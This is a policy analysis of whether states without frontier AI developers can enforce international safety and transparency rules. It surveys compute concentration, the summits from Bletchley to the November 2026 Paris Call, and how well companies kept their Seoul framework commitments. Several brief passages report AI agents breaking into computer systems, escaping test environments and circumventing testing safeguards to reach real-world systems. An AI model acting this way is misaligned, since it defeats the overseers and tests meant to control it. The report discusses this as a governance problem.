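# Can states without frontier AI developers enforce international AI safety and transparency rules?

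## Who builds frontier AI, who does not, and what enforcement requires

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A general-purpose model can do many unrelated jobs, from writing software to summarising medical records, and other companies can build it into their products. A few companies in the United States and China train frontier models, and people use them almost everywhere. Many governments want these companies to test new models for dangerous abilities, disclose the results and report serious accidents, but most of those governments have no such company in their own country. Whether they can enforce these rules anyway, alone or together, is contested, and the answer depends a good deal on what "enforce" means.

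### The companies at the frontier

Legislators find it hard to write capability into a statute, so they tend to rely on computing power ("compute") instead, measured by the arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, a tenth of that. Compute measures what goes into a model, so it is only a proxy for capability, and outsiders have to estimate it when a company doesn't disclose the figure.

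In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks models and chips, estimates how much compute five top frontier developers use. The five are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, and all have American owners. The estimates for the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, range from about 1.7 million at OpenAI to about 615,000 at SpaceXAI.

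Chinese developers are close behind. Every model at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, has come from the United States since 2023. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The gap in hacking skills looks similar. An October 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* places GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Although no Chinese company has held the frontier in this period, seven months is short compared with the time it takes to make laws, and writers on AI governance usually count China as the second home of frontier development.

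Other countries appear a little more often in looser counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 "notable" models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Epoch's staff pick the notable models by hand, for technical advance, historical importance or citations, so a model can make the list and still be far from the frontier. South Korea's science ministry later gave higher 2025 figures for the top three countries, in the same order (59, 35 and 8), and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) repeats them.

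Chips are even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Other sources often give a higher combined share of 90%, as does *Capability club*, a February 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. That figure matches an older Epoch AI count of large chip clusters, which put the US share at about three quarters and China's at 15% as of May 2025. The two counts use different methods, so the difference between the combined shares of 90% and about 82% is not evidence that compute is becoming less concentrated.

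The Chinese figures are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the cluster data, treats them as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illicitly through 2025, and its middle estimate would amount to roughly a third of the country's total. None of this uncertainty could raise the rest of the world's share by much.

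The company that trains a frontier model may not own the chips it uses, and those chips may be in another country. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent most of what they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. American cloud companies also build data centres abroad. A frontier model may therefore involve a developer, a cloud company and a host country, and anyone drafting a rule has to decide which of them it binds.

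### Middle powers, and three awkward cases

International-relations scholars have never agreed on what a middle power is. They have used military strength, wealth, regional influence and self-description as tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate the creation of models, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate. AI policy usually defines middle powers as the "most advanced economies" outside the United States and China, which would exclude Kenya and Nigeria. Both are drafting demanding rules for AI providers, and the paper includes them among its twenty jurisdictions, along with the EU.

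On this account, foreign companies build the models that all twenty use, and a middle power "cannot license or tax" those companies. That is slightly too strong, because a state can tax what a foreign company sells on its territory and can require a permit to sell there. But the account is right about the basic difficulty, which is that the training run, the engineers and the internal records are all abroad.

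A definition by position leaves borderline cases. Schwab and colleagues ask whether any developer headquartered in the country has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, based on published estimates as of 30 July 2026. France comes close because of Mistral AI, and Canada because of Cohere. Both companies train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated compute falls below the threshold. Mistral AI calls itself "a frontier AI company", a label it has an interest in claiming, while Brookings stresses its growing reliance on Nvidia hardware and on Microsoft as financier and customer. The EU's lower threshold might well change France's classification.

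Whether a country counts as having a frontier developer matters less for enforcement than it seems. French authorities can enter Mistral's offices and Canadian authorities can enter Cohere's, but this gives them no leverage over OpenAI or Alibaba. France has about as much leverage over those two companies as Chile does, except that France belongs to the EU's much larger market.

The United Kingdom is harder to place. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a literal reading of the headquarters test would put the country outside the group. Schwab and colleagues include it anyway, which seems the better reading because DeepMind has an American parent, presumably runs mostly on that parent's chips, and is listed under Google's name in Stanford HAI's tally of organisations. British law does reach DeepMind's staff and offices in London, which gives the United Kingdom more legal reach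 over one of the five American-owned developers than any other middle power has. It is unclear how much this helps, since Google could move sensitive work to the United States if operating in London became inconvenient.

Middle powers are unlikely to develop their own frontier AI for some years because of the investment required. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026. By comparison, the European Commission's July 2026 tender for up to seven large AI computing sites combines up to €10 billion of public money with €20 billion or more that the Commission hopes to raise from private investors.

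### Why states without a developer want a say

The most direct reason is that a model can cause harm in any country where people use it. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model will produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls. Local authorities can prosecute someone who uses the model to make these images, but they cannot retrain it. The same holds for help with biological weapons and for AI agents that break into computer systems, as some did during developers' own tests in 2026.

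The other worry is that states without frontier developers depend on foreign ones. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings recounts. Foreign customers lost access because of a decision their own governments had no part in.

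Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had put this unease in political terms five months earlier, on 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Donald Trump was then threatening allies with tariffs and pressing Denmark to give up Greenland, as Global News' *Read the full transcript of Carney’s speech to World Economic Forum* notes. In the transcript, the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026* (2026), Carney said that the old rules-based order had ruptured and that great powers were using tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. He argued that middle powers that bargain alone with a hegemon do so from weakness and end up competing with each other to be the most accommodating. He proposed forming a different coalition for each issue from the states that share enough common ground on it.

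Carney's speech had only one substantive sentence on AI. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the companies that own the giant data centres). He did not call for safety tests or disclosure, so the speech should be cited with care in support of them. He argued for acting together and becoming harder to coerce, and governments that agree may well put their effort into chips and home-grown models. A month later, ECFR applied the speech to AI and recommended that approach. It observed that most middle powers, such as Japan and India, had little interest in joint regulation and put innovation first.

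### Safety standards and transparency requirements

These states might want to enforce two kinds of rules. Safety standards set out what a developer must do about a risk. For example, a standard could require developers to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back release if that ability exceeds a set level. Transparency requirements cover what a developer must disclose to the public or to an authority, such as how much compute went into training.

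A company can meet a safety standard while breaching a transparency rule, or the reverse. If it publishes an honest report admitting that it never tested for biological weapons, it has been transparent but has ignored the safety standard. If it tests carefully and tells nobody, it has met the standard, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from a company that did no testing. The second case is plausible, since Stanford HAI found that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest systems.

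### What it takes to enforce a rule

Enforcement, as used here, has three parts: a duty on an identified party, a way to find out whether that party has met it, and a consequence if it has not. To see why all three matter, suppose a middle power enacts a rule that says only "publish test results before release", with an American developer in mind.

A duty to publish test results before release needs to specify who must publish them, what counts as release, and which tests are required. If it names nobody, the developer that trained the model, the cloud company that serves it from its data centres, and the local firm that built it into a product for hospitals can each say that the duty belongs to another. If "release" is undefined, a developer can offer a model to fifty selected customers for months and call it a preview. And if the rule does not list the tests, a company can publish the results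 of an easy one. A usable duty would say that whoever trains a model must publish the results of listed tests before any outside customer uses it.

Even a perfectly drafted rule would miss dishonest companies if nobody could check what they report. Anyone can see when a careless company publishes nothing. But if a company ran eight tests and published the five that went well, only people with access to its model or records could discover the other three, and the model and records are both in California.

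Even if the authority learns of a violation, perhaps from a former employee, it may have no power to do more than write a letter. Schwab and colleagues report that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings.

Let G be what it costs the company to comply, mostly through delay and the embarrassment of bad results. Let p be the chance that the authority discovers a breach, F the cost of the penalty, and V what the company would lose by leaving the country's market altogether. Breaking the rule costs pF on average, so a company that cares only about money complies when G is smaller than both pF and V.

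If either p or F is zero, the company expects no penalty for breaking the rule, however large the other is. To use invented figures, if G is 50 million dollars and p is one in five, the penalty must exceed 250 million. But if the national market is worth only 40 million to the company, no penalty will work, because the company would rather leave. States can solve this by combining their markets, provided that one set of published results satisfies every member of the group, so that V grows while G stays the same. This is the basic case for states acting together. It ignores reputation, staff opinion and pressure from the company's home government, and pressure from the home government may well outweigh everything in the formula.

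### Two routes to a binding rule

A state can bind a foreign company through its own law if the company's model is sold or used on its territory, wherever the model was trained. It can enforce that law through the company's local revenue, subsidiary or customers. Violations are harder to detect, because the evidence is abroad and the developer may decline to hand it over.

Alternatively, states can bind each other by agreement. The agreement places duties on governments, and each must then pass and apply its own law. This would be by far the stronger route if the United States joined, because American authorities can demand records and question engineers. If neither the United States nor China joins, the signatories are promising to regulate frontier developers that none of them hosts. Such an agreement can still coordinate national laws by committing its members to impose the same market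 rule on the same day.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts both routes. As Schwab and colleagues summarize his argument, the EU's AI Act has faltered through repeated delays, enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and no international instrument can bind a US government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He would have middle powers regulate how people deploy models at home and leave development alone. Schwab and colleagues accept that a middle power acting alone cannot write a treaty that constrains frontier developers, but they think such states can build the practical mechanisms around international instruments. The main disagreement is whether anything short of the home government's consent can change what a frontier developer does before it releases a model.

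## The international commitments that exist and what they oblige anyone to do

Since October 2023, governments and companies have produced at least nine international texts or standing processes on advanced AI. Only one is a treaty, and its drafters were mainly concerned with human rights. The others are political declarations and voluntary codes, plus a scientific panel and a yearly meeting at the United Nations.

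No court will enforce a political declaration, but officials quote it in later negotiations, and a company that has publicly promised outside testing has a weaker case against a law that requires it. These texts often describe what a developer should do, but they rarely assign anyone to check, and none carries a penalty that would apply to a frontier developer.

### Bletchley, Hiroshima and Seoul

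The United Kingdom convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, that the companies building them carry a particular responsibility for safety, and that governments should study the risks together. The declaration lists no tests and sets no deadline. The most durable result was an international scientific review of the evidence, which the participants backed and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. It became the *International AI Safety Report*.

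Two days before Bletchley, the G7 group of wealthy democracies published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Japan chaired the G7 that year and led the work, known as the Hiroshima Process. The code's eleven actions include testing models for risks before and after release, publishing their capabilities and limits, sharing information about incidents and protecting models against theft.

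The code gained a reporting system in February 2025, when the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, opened a questionnaire on how companies carry out the eleven actions. Companies answer in their own words and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. Nobody audits the answers, so a company could describe a testing programme that barely exists. Still, everyone gets the same questions at intervals, and outsiders can see who declined to answer. Japan has kept promoting the process. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026) reports that the Japanese and French leaders agreed at a meeting in April 2026 to pursue international governance along the lines of the process.

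The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are more specific. Sixteen companies made them at a summit that South Korea hosted with the United Kingdom, and four more joined later. The first sixteen included all five American-owned frontier developers, as well as Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

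That last promise is about as strong as a safety standard can be, but each company chooses its own thresholds. Two companies could both keep the promise even if one stopped when a model gave real help to a trained biologist who wanted to make a weapon, and the other stopped only when the model could guide a beginner through the whole process. Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists, and some signatories missed the deadline for theirs. It is much harder for outsiders to judge whether a company stayed below its own threshold, because the test results belong to the company.

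### The only treaty

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Norway, Iceland and Israel were among the first to sign. Japan and Canada followed in February 2025. Eleven non-member states, including Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica and Mexico, took part in the negotiations.

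A state that signs the convention is bound by it only once the state has ratified it and the convention has entered into force. Entry into force comes about three months after five signatories have ratified, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. No signatory had ratified by September 2025, a year after the convention opened for signature, so whether it binds anyone now depends on ratifications since then.

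Even in force, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence would do little about frontier models before release. Each party must ensure that its public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, a party may either apply the convention's own duties or take "other appropriate measures", which gives it considerable discretion. The convention excludes national defence. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with people's rights. Training a model and deciding whether to release it mostly falls within this exclusion. The convention could perhaps apply to a test in which an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers, though the negotiators probably did not have that case in mind.

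Parties to the convention must set up domestic oversight and report regularly to a conference of all the parties. The conference can discuss a poor report, but it cannot fine a state or a company.

### Paris, the United Nations and New Delhi

Governments had expected the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, to turn the companies' separate thresholds into common ones. According to TVC News, the understanding in 2024 was that Paris would define "red-lines", or levels of risk that would require international action. France, which chaired the summit with India, focused mainly on investment and public benefit instead. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, says that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised", and that organisations working on company safety frameworks presented their work in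 hotels around the city.

The summit's final text, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), set no common thresholds. Sixty-one countries signed at first, including China, France and India, according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*. They agreed on open, inclusive and ethical AI and on avoiding market concentration. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, apparently for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. A British spokesperson said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

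The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments and other participants, scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, but the appointments passed easily.

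Neither body can demand a document from a company, but the panel can give states without their own testing institute a shared account of the risks. In September 2026 it released a brief on AI safety and loss of human control, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from frontier companies and AI safety institutes to engage with it (Emirati news agency WAM, 2026), though their participation is also voluntary.

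India hosted the following summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations endorsed its declaration, including the United States and China, which had not both endorsed a summit declaration since Bletchley. The declaration covers access to AI, its economic uses and voluntary cooperation, including a shared collection of tools for making AI trustworthy. An American delegate told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI, so its signature was hardly a change of policy. Separately, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised to share aggregated data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. Testing in more languages has some bearing on safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in another language. But the companies did not promise to hold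 back a model that failed those tests.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments at several companies, and AI safety returned to the diplomatic agenda. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal on 21 September, at the opening of the UN's annual high-level week. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre told the Norwegian press that they were responding to concerns expressed by people in AI companies. The one-page official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), mentions AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems, and makes three demands.

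1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
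3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders had urged binding measures. However, their text calls for the companies themselves to develop the protocols that include mandatory testing, and a company cannot impose a legal duty on itself. The leaders may have used "mandatory" to mean that governments should eventually require the tests, or that a company should make testing a fixed step in its own procedure, which several companies would say they already do. The wording fits the second reading better, though the first is probably closer to what Støre and Stubb want.

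The other two demands fall on governments, but their wording is weak. A state can "further develop" standards indefinitely and "explore" an institution for years without creating one. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports, the call sets no technical thresholds and creates neither an agency nor a global testing regime. Its signatories govern some large markets and could have promised to keep untested models out of them, but did not.

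News reports give different numbers of signatories, mainly because they count different things. The list of 21 September has 22 names, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, so it represents 20 states and the Commission. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), Stanciuc counts 21 countries a day later, perhaps by counting Finland twice, although another state could have joined by then. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives the right total but calls Singapore the only Asian country on the list, which also includes Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

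The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the September call. Reports have differed on whether France joined later. France is not on the Finnish president's list, and the declaration it sponsored in November cites the call among earlier efforts without endorsing it.

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, thinks the signatories chose the wrong approach. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He says the EU and the American government could act immediately by enforcing European law and the ordinary laws against computer intrusion. He expects the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would soon end the irresponsible conduct. His point about delay is hard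 to answer, but his remedy depends partly on the American government, and two days before the call Donald Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

The September call was addressed to companies, but no company signed it. France tried to get companies and governments to agree to one text. In June, Emmanuel Macron had gathered AI executives and G7 leaders at Evian, where OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an "international forum" in which countries could draw up guardrails (WGAU Radio, 2026). On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about fifty participants, many of them by video. They included the leaders of eight other countries and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

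The result was the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which also circulates under another title, as in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories appear in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026):

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
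- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Civil society:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French foreign-policy institute.

Ten companies signed, though some reports mention seven. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) explains that executives from seven companies attended the meeting.

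The signatories made three sets of commitments. On evaluation, they will establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They will publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository. The work will draw on the network of national AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

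The repository could be useful even without enforcement powers. At present, one company may report that its model failed a hacking test and another that its model passed a different one, and a regulator in Oslo can't tell which model is more dangerous. Results in the same format would at least make that comparison possible. The word "non-sensitive" is a problem, though, because if the developer decides what is sensitive, it can leave out embarrassing results along with hazardous ones.

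On accountability, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation. This is the closest any of the declarations comes to a legal duty, but its effect depends on which authority counts as competent. If it is the developer's home government, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to follow the standards of the United States, which has not signed. If it is the authority in any country where the model is used, the companies have promised to obey local law, which they already had to do. The commitment would add most where a government recognises a standard without making it law.

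According to ABC Color, developers promised to publish their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, set up mechanisms to interrupt their operation, and strengthen internal supervision. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. That could matter more than the rest, since whoever is liable would have to pay for a failure. But it requires legislation, and the governments have promised only clarification.

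The signatories also agreed to improve early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. These could help with detection, but an engineer in San Francisco who reports to a ministry in Ottawa would still need protection under American law, which Canada can't provide.

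The two official copies of the text differ on verification, which bears on enforcement. The Élysée's version names "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification" as the areas where results are urgent, while the Canadian version leaves out verification. Canada posted its copy about an hour before the Élysée did, so it may be an earlier draft. The difference has no legal effect because neither version is binding.

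The Paris Call puts governments and companies under the same text. The French presidency presented it as the first declaration to gather companies' commitments to an internationally coordinated response, which is fair only in a narrow sense, because companies had already made detailed promises of their own at Seoul. All five American-owned frontier developers took part there. Of those five, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed in Paris. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI did not, and neither did any Chinese developer. Several of the signatories, such as the video company Synthesia, are not frontier developers by any usual measure.

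Critics have focused on what happens if a signatory does nothing. The French AI safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it has no shared risk limits. According to Libnanews (2026), the Élysée's communiqué gave neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions. BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

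### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who signed | Who stayed out | Duty | Who checks | After a breach | What middle powers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process code (October 2023) | G7 governments and the EU; companies opt in | China | Voluntary: eleven actions for developers, with OECD reporting since 2025 | Nobody audits; the OECD publishes companies' answers | Nothing | Japan led the drafting; the OECD runs the reporting |
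| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 states, including the US and China, and the EU | States outside the invited group | Political: study risks and cooperate | Nobody | Nothing | The UK convened |
| Seoul Commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others | Voluntary: publish a safety framework; hold back a model if its risks are intolerable | Each company; the public can read the frameworks | Nothing beyond criticism | South Korea and the UK convened |
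| Council of Europe Framework Convention (September 2024) | The EU, UK, US, Norway and others; Japan and Canada later | China | Binding on states that ratify, once in force: protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National oversight bodies; a conference of the parties | No international penalty | European states and eleven outsiders negotiated; the Council of Europe hosts the secretariat |
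| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | 61 states at first, including China and India | US, UK | Political: general principles | Nobody | Nothing | France and India convened |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (August 2025) | The UN General Assembly created them | The US opposed the panel's membership | None for companies | The panel reviews evidence, not compliance | Nothing | Spain and Costa Rica steered the negotiations |
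| New Delhi texts (February 2026) | 86 states, including the US and China, and two organisations; companies made separate pledges | Neither leading state | Voluntary: cooperation; companies share usage data and test in more languages | Nobody | Nothing | India convened |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | 20 states and the European Commission | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India | Political: three demands | Nobody; the third demand is to explore a new institution | Nothing | Finland and Norway initiated; the other states signed |
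| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six states, ten companies, four civil-society bodies | US, China, UK, Japan, Google, Meta | Political: common evaluation, disclosure, outside testing, incident reporting | No designated body | No announced sanction | France convened; five other states signed |

### What middle powers contributed

Middle powers did most of the diplomatic work behind these texts. They hosted every summit in the series and started both of the latest declarations. Hosting gives a state influence over a summit's subject, but much less over who accepts obligations. The United Kingdom made catastrophic risk the theme in 2023, France turned to investment in 2025, and India turned to development and access in 2026. Both leading states endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, which contain almost no obligations, but neither signed the two declarations of late 2026, which have firmer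 language on testing.

The middle powers are divided. Of the six states in the Paris Call, all but France had signed the September call. The other fifteen September states, including Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore, were not among the first signatories in Paris. The EU, which makes the binding rules for France, Finland and the Netherlands, was not among them either. According to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the list of participants had no official EU representative. Some of these absences may mean little, since Macron assembled a small group and the declaration remains open to new signatories.

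Japan's absence looks more deliberate. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the meeting and supported closer technical exchange on evaluation, but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. The Japanese company Sakana AI did sign. Britain's government did not sign either, though its prime minister attended the meeting and Synthesia, a London company, signed.

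Okolo and Raji (2026) make a different criticism, that African and Asian states had little part in the drafting. The signature lists support this fairly well for Africa. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed at Bletchley, and Kenya and South Africa signed the September call, but no African state has led any of these texts outside the UN process, where every member has a seat. Sierra Leone's leader attended the Paris meeting, but the country did not sign. The criticism is too broad for Asia, because Japan led the Hiroshima Process, South Korea co-hosted at Seoul, and India co-chaired one summit and hosted another. It applies better to states such as Indonesia and the Philippines, which signed at Bletchley and have had no visible drafting role since. Signature lists are weak evidence of influence, though, because they don't record who proposed or deleted a sentence.

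Who takes part in drafting matters for enforcement because a market rule becomes stronger as more countries apply it. A government that first saw the text when asked to sign has less reason to spend money and political capital on applying it. The second September demand, for access to expertise and trusted evaluation in all regions, may be an attempt to give such governments a stake in enforcement, but no signatory has attached a budget to it.

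### What comes next

The United Kingdom takes over the presidency of the G20 from the United States for 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement that year, and in November he offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 12 November, covers AI security and international governance. It links Britain to Norway, one of the two states behind a call that Britain had not signed.

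Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, and the UN's Global Dialogue moves to New York the same year. Japan wants to host a later summit, and France supports this. The Paris signatories have to build their evaluation framework and repository but have no published deadline.

Of these venues, the G20 is the most direct route to the governments that could compel a frontier developer, because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so either country can block any text that would bind its own companies.

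## Whether companies keep their voluntary commitments

The declarations and codes agreed since 2023 carry no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments, so any pressure to keep them has to come from people who notice a breach. A published commitment gives those people a standard to judge the company by. If a company has said it will test whether each new model can assist with biological weapons, a journalist can ask for the results, an employee can object to a launch that skipped the tests, and a minister can raise the matter when the company next wants a permit for a data centre. Investors may read a missing report as a sign of careless management. Without the commitment, each of them would first have to argue that the company should test at all.

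The penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment is a loss of reputation, which hurts a company more when it depends on the people whose opinion of it falls. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that developers respond to public assessment especially when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. A company that hires easily and sells little in a given country has less reason to worry about bad press there.

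A promise also makes a later law harder to oppose, for rivals as well as for the company that gave it. But it can delay a law too. A public commitment can create the illusion of action while the company changes nothing, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a safety framework. Most frameworks use what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", under which the company takes a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability.

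*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four frameworks in September 2024, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the coding start-up Magic. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there did not prompt those two.

When the deadline passed, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, graded the sixteen original signatories. Six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The grades are one campaigning group's judgement. Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, now SpaceXAI, were among the companies that did not fully meet the commitments, according to the group's press release, published by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI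 Companies Fell Short* (2025).

Several companies published late. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty eventual signatories had a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests models and helped to popularise such frameworks. The twelve include all five American-owned frontier developers. Six signatories had published nothing that METR counts: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* treats IBM and Samsung as partial cases, because IBM only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight companies, including IBM and Samsung, as failures and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories published.

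Twelve of the twenty companies published frameworks, eight of them after the September 2024 count. That is a fair result for a promise with no penalty. But Mistral was not among the twelve, which is a problem for anyone relying on governments to apply pressure. France hosted the summit that served as the deadline, so either its government did not press Mistral, the country's best-known AI company, or Mistral did not give way.

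### What the frameworks commit companies to

Publishing a framework is easier than writing one that would stop a launch. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary treatment). Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

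The benchmark is deliberately demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. A company that copied the best provision any developer has already adopted on each criterion would score 54%, which may be a more informative figure. The usual defence that AI is too new for firm rules therefore doesn't explain the gap between 18% and 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third, which is a reason for some caution about G42's score.

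METR checked the twelve frameworks for particular elements but did not grade them. Every signatory had promised at Seoul to hold back a model that was too dangerous, but only nine frameworks have conditions for halting deployment, only eight have conditions for halting development, and Cohere's has neither.

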